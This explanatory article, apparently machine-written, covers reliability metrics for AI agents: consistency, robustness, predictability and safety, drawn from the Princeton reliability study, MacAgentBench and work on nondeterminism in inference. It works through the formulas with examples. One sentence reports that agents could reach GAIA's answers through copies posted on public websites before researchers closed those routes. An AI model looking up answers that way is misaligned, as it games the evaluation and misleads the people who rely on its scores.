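# Reliability metrics for AI models: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

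## What does reliability mean for an AI model, and why is accuracy not enough?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to reply to whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on language models. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a code interpreter. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model those tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. A test score measures the model and scaffold together, so the same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

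Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for judging success. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and accuracy is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study and the most complete on the subject so far, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that agent benchmarks typically report a single accuracy figure from one run of each task in a fixed environment. Reliability metrics supplement that figure by measuring how an agent behaves when someone repeats a task, rewords it or disables a tool partway through, how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and how bad its failures are.

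### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two agents can both average 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks but behave differently across runs. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks on every run and fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, independently on every run. On a single run, each agent solves about 60 tasks, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart.

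Running each agent five times on the same 100 tasks shows the difference between them. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks in all five runs. The erratic agent has a 0.6 chance of solving each task on any run, so its chance of solving a task five times in a row is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and it solves only about 8 of the 100 tasks every time. It fails about one task every time (0.4⁵ = 0.010), and its results on the other 91 or so change from run to run.

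A company can find out which 60 tasks the steady agent solves, assign it those and keep the other 40 for its staff. The erratic agent has no fixed set of tasks that it solves. But it solves 99 of the 100 tasks at least once in five tries, so it may well be the better choice where an easy and trustworthy check can identify the successful attempt, such as software tests that new code has to pass. Which agent is better depends on the use, and accuracy doesn't help a company choose between them.

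An average hides more than variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong subfolder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Each mistake counts as one failed run. *New Paper*, a companion essay for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature.

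### What engineers mean by reliability

Reliability has a narrower meaning in systems engineering than in everyday use. It is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) shorten this to "continuity of correct service" and treat it as one attribute of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. They define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

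Their scheme already covers much of what AI researchers now want to measure. It separates signalled failures, where the system detects the problem and warns its users, from unsignalled ones. It also sorts failures into severity levels, and engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level.

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may contribute at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Industrial process control similarly uses the Safety Integrity Levels defined in the standard IEC 61508, which tie the target failure probability and the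 rigour of the development work to the consequences of a dangerous failure.

Rabanser and colleagues explain that calculations of this kind require a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and a bounded set of operating conditions. None of these is settled for an agent that takes requests in ordinary language and browses the open web. The agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so a correct result doesn't rule out failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages it will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing.

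The lack of a written specification is probably the smaller obstacle. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what people intend the system to do, so a system can comply with its written specification and still fail. They accept that failures judged this way can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgment to identify. Anyone who evaluates agents faces the same difficulty when deciding whether a run broke a rule.

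The open range of inputs is a harder problem, because a failure rate means little without a known set of demands to average over. Aviation has the same problem with emergency lighting and certain escape equipment, since so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of the scenarios. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's non-binding guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough, therefore makes an exception for this equipment and accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. Agent testing at present looks much more like that exception than the one-in-a-billion rule, because researchers demonstrate behaviour under conditions they have chosen, and the result holds for those conditions.

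Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more hopeful about the classical methods. They require any reliability claim to include a failure definition, an operating envelope (the intended users, inputs and tools) and documented evidence. With these in place, they argue, most of the classical methods still work once some terms are redefined. Retraining a model counts as a repair. Exposure, which for an airliner means flight hours, is measured in task-hours or tool calls. Evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change.

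Rabanser and colleagues have the same goal and differ mainly on the order of work. They offer a "working operationalization", meaning measures that researchers can compute today while the formal definitions are still missing. A score on their metrics therefore describes behaviour in a test, not the probability of trouble-free operation in the field.

### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues identify four concerns that recur under different names in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways, process control and medical devices. They break these concerns down into twelve metrics.

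| Dimension | Plain question | A precedent in engineering | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task give the same result again? | Deterministic behaviour of flight-critical software | Outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does the result hold when conditions change? | Sensor tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration | Accuracy with and without tool faults, new data formats and reworded requests |
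| Predictability | Can anyone see the failure coming? | Nuclear risk models that cover thousands of failure modes | Stated confidence and actual success |
| Safety | Does the damage stay within bounds? | Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures | Frequency and severity of broken rules |

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues compare reliability in an AI model with what people expect of a reliable coworker, who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits when they are unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix.

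Consistency and robustness correspond to reliability in the classical sense, and safety to the attribute of the same name. Predictability is closest to the older idea of a signalled failure. The study leaves out availability and maintainability on the grounds that they depend on the servers, not the agent's behaviour. The four dimensions are not definitive. Pan and colleagues keep all four and add recoverability and governability, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. According to their essay, however, they fixed the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the selection.

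Safety here means keeping operational harm within bounds, measured by how often an agent breaks a stated rule while doing legitimate work and how serious each breach is. In AI research, the word often refers instead to alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims its makers and users intend, or to resistance to deliberate misuse. Alignment is a separate question because an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user never wanted.

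The Princeton study's coverage of robustness is similarly limited to faults, changed environments and reworded prompts. It doesn't cover attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone instructs an agent to carry out an unauthorized task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists robustness to attack separately from robustness to those other conditions.

### How the Princeton study works

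Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). GPT-5.2 appears twice, once in its ordinary form and once as a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. They ran each model on two benchmarks with one scaffold per benchmark, so they could not measure how much a different scaffold would change the results.

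GAIA is a test for general-purpose assistants. Its questions are conceptually simple, and people typically get more than 90% of them right, but they require an agent to search the web, read files, run code and combine what it finds. The answer is usually a short fact and has to match the reference answer exactly, apart from formatting. The study uses 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps up to six or more.

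τ-bench (the Greek letter tau) simulates customer service. The agent talks with a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and makes changes such as cancelling a booking or paying a refund, all under written policy rules. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. That criterion is clear but it covers only the end result: an agent can skip the identity check, change the right booking and still pass.

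The study uses only the 26 verified airline tasks in τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Each remaining task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models on τ-bench deserve little weight.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At zero, the remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changing load on the servers. Reasoning models do not let users adjust the temperature, so they ran at the developer's default, and comparing their consistency with that of the other models mixes two kinds of variation. The researchers also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent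 than they would at the most accurate setting, which is sometimes higher.

The robustness tests changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user. A GAIA question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Environment.** Data and tools kept their meaning but changed their format. A field named flight_number turned into flightNumber, and 14:00 into 2:00 PM.
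- **Faults.** Each call to a tool or outside service had a probability of 0.2 of running into a simulated fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

Each call in the fault test had a 0.2 probability of a simulated fault, but the test was milder than that sounds because up to three retries followed each fault. The retries succeeded with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Rabanser and colleagues describe these as the agent's retries, but in their pseudocode the test software makes them before the agent receives anything. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agent received an error in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021 of calls, or about one in 48.

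To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100 after it had finished, with the full record of the run in view. This rating can help a user decide whether to accept a result, but it comes too late to stop an agent from starting a task it will fail. They chose self-assessment because it needs only the access that ordinary customers of these models have. To measure safety, they used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another's conduct. It read the record of each run, checked it against a list of rules for that benchmark, and rated the severity of any violations. The researchers acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems of its own.

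The overall reliability score is an average of averages:

- Consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource consistency) / 3, where trajectory consistency is itself the mean of two measures, one for the kinds of action an agent takes and one for their order.
- Robustness = (fault + environment + prompt robustness) / 3.
- Predictability = 1 minus the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome.
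- Overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

Weighting the top-level dimensions equally gives the individual metrics rather unequal weights. The Brier-based score makes up a third of the total, while outcome consistency, which separates the steady agent from the erratic one, makes up a ninth. Two of the twelve metrics, calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate) and discrimination (whether confidence separates successes from failures), have no weight of their own because the Brier score reflects both.

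The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. If an agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and does the worst possible damage in the other, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were averaged into the overall score as a fourth equal part, that disaster would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint.

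The same objection applies, though less strongly, to the three dimensions that are included in the average. An agent that scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for predictability gets 0.7 overall, the same as an agent that scores 0.7 on each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal that adopts many of these measures, drops the composite score for that sector and calls for a minimum acceptable result on the metrics, set before testing begins.

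## If a model repeats the same task, does it get the same result?

Researchers test this by running an agent several times on each task and comparing the runs. The most basic measure compares whether each run succeeded. Runs that reach the same result can still take different steps or differ greatly in cost, and separate measures cover those differences.

### Counting successes with pass@k and pass^k

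pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. With a single run (k = 1), both equal accuracy. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level and pass^k can only fall or stay level, so a wide gap between them means that results vary from run to run. For the steady agent described earlier, which solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, both stay at 60% however large k is. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%.

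pass@k is the more useful figure when someone can cheaply pick out the successful attempt, and pass^k when every run counts. An airline can't let an agent attempt a customer's refund five times and keep the best result. For pass^k, Rabanser and colleagues cite the 2024 paper in which Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench.

Both probabilities have to be estimated from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those n runs. C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates for the task are therefore:

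- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task and k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three of those runs. Only one run failed, so none of the ten choices contains only failures, and pass@3 = 1 − 0/10 = 1. Four of the choices contain only successes, so pass^3 = 4/10 = 0.4. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average of that metric's estimates over all tasks.

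Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.8³ = 0.512 in this example, is simpler but overestimates pass^3 on average. If the agent's true chance of success is 0.8, its true pass^3 is 0.512. Over many batches of five runs, the cubed rates average about 0.585, while the estimates from counting the choices average exactly 0.512.

pass^k depends on accuracy as well as repeatability. An agent that fails a task on every run gets a pass^k of 0 for it, even though its results never vary. Separating the two requires a measure that treats constant failure and constant success alike.

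### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, compares the variation in an agent's results with the largest variation possible. Each run counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If p̂ is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the variance of those ones and zeros is p̂(1 − p̂). It is 0 when all runs agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half succeed and half fail. Subtracting the ratio of the two from 1 gives the score for the task:

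1 − p̂(1 − p̂) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p̂ + 4p̂² = (2p̂ − 1)²

The score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement, and the study averages it over all tasks. Outcome consistency equals 2A − 1, where A is the probability that two independent runs have the same result.

The score drops sharply even if only one run out of five gives a different result. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Its score for that request is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. They point out that such an airline could face legal liability and reputational damage, because customers in the same circumstances would receive different decisions.

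The first public version of the study, a preprint, used a different formula that contained a mistake. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, that formula divided the sample variance by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. The sample variance, which statisticians use to estimate the variance of a whole population from a few observations, is larger than the variance of the runs themselves by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs.

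For four successes in five runs, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the sample variance is 0.16 × 5/4 = 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by 0.16 gives 1.25, and 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula replaced with 0. The ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results because p̂(1 − p̂) cancels out, so each of these tasks scored 0, whether the runs split four to one or three to two.

| Successes in five runs | Variance of the runs | Preprint's score | Corrected score |
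|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |

Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The corrected formula uses the variance of the runs and divides it by 0.25. Both changes were necessary because dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by itself would still have given every mixed task a score of 0.

The preprint's figures give the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is not what they were intended to measure. The formula is one reason they can't be compared with the final scores. Another is that the Princeton researchers found and closed three ways agents could get at GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file on public websites, before producing the final results.

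### What five runs can't show

Estimating consistency from only five runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Suppose it has a one-half chance of success on a task, so its true consistency is 0. Five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score is 0.04, from a three-to-two split. By luck, the runs sometimes split four to one or all agree, which gives a higher score, and the expected score is 0.2.

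In general, the expected score exceeds the true value by four times the variance of p̂, or 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the true chance of success and K is the number of independent runs. The excess is largest for tasks on which the agent is least consistent and zero for tasks it always solves or always fails. With five runs, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × the true consistency, so a reader can correct a published score by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8. A score of 0.70, for example, suggests a true consistency of about 0.63.

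Princeton University researchers explain that the metric should describe the runs they observed, not estimate the behaviour of a larger population. That is reasonable for comparing agents that all ran five times. But a company deciding whether to use an agent cares about its future runs, so it needs the correction. Anyone comparing studies with different numbers of runs needs it too.

Small samples can also miss occasional failures. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and it then gets the same score as an agent that never fails. On τ-bench's 26 tasks, a single run can noticeably change the score. If that run fails instead of succeeding, and the other four runs of the task succeed, outcome consistency drops by 0.64/26, or about 0.025.

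The formula also compares only whether runs succeed or fail, not the answers they give. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a GAIA question has an outcome consistency of 1 on that question, even though a user would see the answers as inconsistent.

### Comparing routes and costs

Trajectory consistency measures whether an agent takes the same actions each time it runs a task. A trajectory is the sequence of actions in one run, such as searching the web, opening a page and running code. Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs (ten pairs for five runs) in two ways.

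The first comparison ignores order and looks only at the mix of actions, meaning the share of each type. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. To calculate it, one averages the two mixes, measures how far each departs from that average, and takes the mean of the two departures:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

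KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all action types of P × log₂(P/M), with Q in place of P for the second run. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if the runs share no action types. If one run is half searches and half page views and another is all searches, the divergence is about 0.31. Trajectory consistency for the mix of actions is 1 minus the average divergence.

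The second comparison takes order into account by using the edit (Levenshtein) distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Dividing this by the length of the longer sequence gives a figure between 0 and 1, and the score is again 1 minus the average.

Suppose an agent searches, reads, searches, reads and answers in its first run, then searches twice, reads twice and answers in its second. Both runs contain two searches, two reads and one answer, so the score for the mix of actions is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of five actions, so the score for order is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

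Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls to the model or its tools vary between runs. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The score is e⁻ˣ, where x is the average of these coefficients, so it is 1 when there is no variation and approaches 0 as variation increases. They include only successful runs, because a run that fails early may use fewer resources simply because it stopped sooner.

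An agent may complete every task and still be hard to budget for because its token use varies between runs. If it uses 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) on four runs and 50,000 on the fifth, the mean is 10,800 and the standard deviation is 19,600. The coefficient of variation is about 1.81, which gives a score of 0.16 for tokens.

Variation in the steps an agent takes can be harmless or even useful. A coding agent may produce equally good work whether it writes tests before or after the code, and an agent that tries different approaches may cope better with an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where such flexibility is valuable. Trajectory consistency matters more when an auditor has to confirm that an agent followed a set procedure.

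### How consistent the Princeton agents were

Outcome consistency was modest for most of the 15 models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, with a median of 0.70. With five runs per task, mixed results lower a task's score by either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point. The best agent's score of 0.87 therefore means that its results changed from run to run on 14% to 20% of tasks. That share is 31% to 47% at the median score and 47% to 70% at the lowest.

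An agent can score high on outcome consistency and still be bad at the tasks. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that solves 79.1%. The weaker agent is consistent mostly because it keeps failing. It also has the lowest trajectory scores of all 15 agents, at 0.77 for the mix of actions and 0.58 for their order, so the steps it takes before failing vary a great deal from run to run.

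This may partly explain one of the study's more surprising findings, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. But small models also tend to solve fewer tasks, and an agent fails the same way every time on tasks far beyond its ability. Outcome consistency alone can't separate these explanations.

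The results by difficulty are similarly ambiguous. Depending on the model, consistency mostly rose or fell steadily from GAIA's easiest level to its hardest, although one might expect it to be lowest on the medium tasks, since agents would usually solve the easy ones and usually fail the hard ones. Rabanser and colleagues think some models become more consistent on hard tasks because they fail them so regularly.

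The study also found that agents choose similar actions on each run but vary their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of limited planning ability. On the tracker, every agent scores 0.09 to 0.19 higher for its mix of actions than for their order.

The formulas guarantee that the score for order can never exceed the score for the mix of actions, whatever the agent. If two runs have different mixes, their sequences must differ by at least as much, and even runs with the same mix may differ in order. Only the size of the gap is evidence about agents, and it could reflect harmless reordering as well as poor planning.

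Resource use was also hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Resource consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation in resource use of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. On GAIA, most models had lower resource consistency on harder tasks. Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a "try harder" strategy.

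### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable next token, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice the output often varies, mainly because a model's arithmetic can depend on how many other people are using the server.

Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

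A graphics processor splits a calculation among many cores, and if it adds the partial results in whatever order the cores finish, the total may change from one run to the next. Horace He found in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, that this effect doesn't account for the variation in models' results, although many engineers had blamed it. The calculations that a model performs to produce text rarely use operations in which the finishing order matters. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, he got exactly the same result every time.

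He traced the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation, divide the work differently for large and small batches. With a large batch, one core may add up a whole row of numbers. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so several cores each add up part of the row and then combine their totals. Changing the batch size therefore changes the order of the additions.

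The server produces the same results when it processes exactly the same batch of requests. But users can't see or control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so to them the output varies unpredictably. The same problem occurs on servers that use ordinary processors or Google's specialised AI chips, so the processor type isn't the cause.

The numerical differences are usually tiny. They matter when two possible next tokens have almost the same probability, because a small change can then change which one is more likely. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the outputs of two runs may diverge completely.

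Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by asking Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

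Both versions are true, so this difference is harmless. An early difference is riskier for an agent. If it words a search query differently, it may find different pages and reach a different answer.

### What batch-invariant kernels achieve

The remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Three operations need them: matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales the numbers between steps) and attention (which relates each token to earlier ones). Attention is the hardest, because its result must also stay the same when the server processes a long text in several pieces. The Lab solved this by fixing the size of each piece of the calculation and letting the number of pieces vary.

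With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, a first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds. That is about 60% longer than the standard software, although the Lab had put little work into optimising it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the Lab's method for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers.

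Operators who run an open model on their own servers can therefore get identical output for identical input. Customers of commercial models depend on the provider to install these kernels. Agents have further sources of variation that no kernel can remove. Rabanser and colleagues partly attribute the uneven costs on GAIA to web pages and outside tools that change between runs. The kernels also don't require a temperature of zero, and many applications deliberately use a higher one to vary the output.

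Deterministic output would also make outcome consistency less informative. Suppose an operator runs the erratic agent, which has a 60% chance of solving each task, on a fully deterministic system with web pages and tools that never change. The agent would solve about 60 of the 100 tasks on its first run and the same ones on every later run. Its outcome consistency would rise from near 0 to 1, while its accuracy stayed the same. The agent would be easier to test and debug, but a slightly different wording of a task might still change the result. A perfect consistency score would therefore be a poor guide to how the agent would handle requests from real users.

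### Where failures fall in MacAgentBench

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and success rates over several attempts for more recent agents. It tested 16 models on everyday Mac tasks, such as setting an alarm, exporting a presentation or saving a one-time password from an email. A fixed program, rather than an LLM judge, checked the computer afterwards to determine whether the agent had succeeded. The models ran at their default temperatures.

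The best combination was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It solved 73.7% of tasks on a single attempt, 85.2% at least once in four attempts and 58.6% in all four.

The four attempts were probably not identical. Fu and colleagues made four variants of each of 169 original tasks, 676 in all, by rewording the instructions and changing details such as file names and dates. Every figure they report for four attempts is a multiple of 1/169, which suggests that they counted the four variants of each task as its four attempts. If so, a model may pass some attempts and fail others because the wording or details changed, as well as by chance, which makes this a stricter test than repeating an identical task.

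On that reading, the percentages translate into numbers of tasks:

| Model and scaffold | Accuracy on one attempt | Never solved | Solved in 1 to 3 attempts | Solved in all 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen and mouse only | 39.2% | 87 | 34 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AgentS3 | 66.9% | 30 | 54 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 73.7% | 25 | 45 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 63.3% | 29 | 72 | 68 |
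| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.7% | 29 | 75 | 65 |

If every task were equally difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw would have a 73.7% chance of success on each attempt. It would then solve 1 − 0.263⁴ = 99.5% of tasks at least once and 0.737⁴ = 29.5% in all four attempts. It actually solved 85.2% at least once and 58.6% in all four. Its failures are concentrated on certain tasks, so it resembles the steady agent more than the erratic one.

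Part of the reason is that OpenClaw comes with a library of skills, which are ready-made instructions for particular programs and services. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89.4% of the tasks that a skill covered and 45.6% of the others. This difference doesn't explain all of the concentration. Tasks within the groups must also differ greatly in difficulty, because if the tasks in each group were equally difficult, and the groups were the right size to give the overall success rate of 73.7%, the agent would solve about 97% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 43% all four times.

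The same figures allow an estimate of outcome consistency. The agent succeeded in 498 of the 676 attempts. The 99 tasks that it always solved account for 396 of these successes, which leaves 102 among the 45 tasks with mixed results. Depending on how those 102 are distributed across the 45 tasks, the agent's outcome consistency is between 0.75 and 0.80. This is within the range of the Princeton scores, although using four attempts per task inflates the score slightly more than using five.

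GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, shows why a company might want both pass@k and pass^k. In OpenClaw, it solved 82.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts, almost as many as Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 38.5% in all four, about 20 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two models can solve a similar set of tasks but Claude Opus 4.6 does so far more consistently. This would make little difference to someone who can check the results and try again, but it is a good reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 when every attempt needs to work.

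The comparison applies to these models in this scaffold. With only the screen and mouse, GPT-5.4 solved 36.7% of tasks in all four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had its fewest mixed results in that setting, 34 tasks compared with 45 in OpenClaw, because it failed more than half of the tasks in all four attempts. Repeated attempts can't solve tasks like these, and neither can majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several runs.

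## Does performance survive changes that should not matter?

In the Princeton study's repeated runs, every agent received exactly the same request each time. In ordinary use, people ask for the same thing in different words, companies rename the fields in their databases, and servers time out. Robustness tests make changes like these on purpose and measure how much accuracy falls. They don't cover deliberate attacks, which need separate tests.

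### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal conditions, and cap the result at 1:

robustness ratio = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

An agent that solves 60% of tasks as written and 48% after someone rewords them gets a robustness score of 48/60 = 0.8. An agent that drops from 30% to 24% gets the same score. Dividing by normal accuracy puts strong and weak agents on the same scale, although the stronger agent here lost twice as many tasks.

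The researchers calculate the ratio separately for reworded instructions ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"), for altered tool interfaces and data formats, and for faults such as timeouts. Rewording and reformatting keep all the information available, but a fault makes some of it unavailable, so the agent has to try again or find another way.

### Keeping the meaning the same

A rewording test works only if the reworded request asks for the same thing as the original. Suppose a GAIA question asks for a distance rounded to the nearest thousand kilometres, and a paraphrase in the style of a hurried user leaves out the rounding. An agent that gives the unrounded distance has answered the question it received, but it fails because GAIA requires an exact match to the rounded answer. That failure then counts as fragility in the ratio.

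Having a model write the paraphrases, as the Princeton study did, makes large tests practical, but some requests are hard to reword without changing their meaning or expected answer. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used Qwen3 14B, a small open model, to try to write up to ten equivalent versions of each of 236 questions. Fourteen questions, or 6%, had no acceptable version, and the researchers dropped them from the comparison. For two others, the model repeatedly failed to produce a rewrite, so the researchers instead used a fixed rule that swaps capitalised words on either side of an "and".

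Questions about language are probably an extreme case, since the exact wording may be what the question is about. But in any field, a test that drops questions that are awkward to rephrase may leave out the ones where rephrasing does the most harm.

Mechanical changes avoid the problem. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) scatters punctuation marks and capital letters through questions such as "Who is the richest person in the world who didn't finish high school?" The mildest punctuation setting adds one stray comma to the question, and the strongest attaches brackets, dashes or full stops to almost every word. A simple program can make these changes without altering the meaning, and researchers can make them more severe until performance drops. But few people type like that, so a model's score on such a test may be a poor guide to how it copes with real customers.

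### Faults, formats and wording in the Princeton results

Rewording lowered the agents' accuracy more than faults or new formats did. The scores on Princeton University's tracker for the 15 agents are:

| Type of change | Lowest ratio | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool interfaces and data formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

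Eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score for faults. Rewording gives the lowest of the three scores for 13 of the 15. The median rewording score is 0.87, which means an agent loses about one in eight of its successes when the wording changes. The most fragile agent loses about one in four. The latest models generally do a little better than earlier ones. However, the agent that ranks first for overall reliability scores 0.84 on rewording, below the median, so overall rank is a poor guide for a company whose customers phrase things in many ways.

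Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the agents handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in wording. The difference may partly reflect how strong each test was. The rewording test changed the wording of every task, while many runs of the fault test may have contained no error that the agent could see. If the test software retried failed calls itself, as the study's pseudocode indicates, the agent received an error in only 2.1% of its calls. Over ten calls, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%.

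An agent that gave up at the first error would therefore still complete about 81% of the ten-call runs it would otherwise have completed. Its fault score would be 0.81, the same as the lowest score on the tracker. With 30 calls per run, its score would be 0.53. A near-perfect score on such a mild test is weak evidence that an agent can recover from faults, and it doesn't show that agents cope better with broken tools than with new wording.

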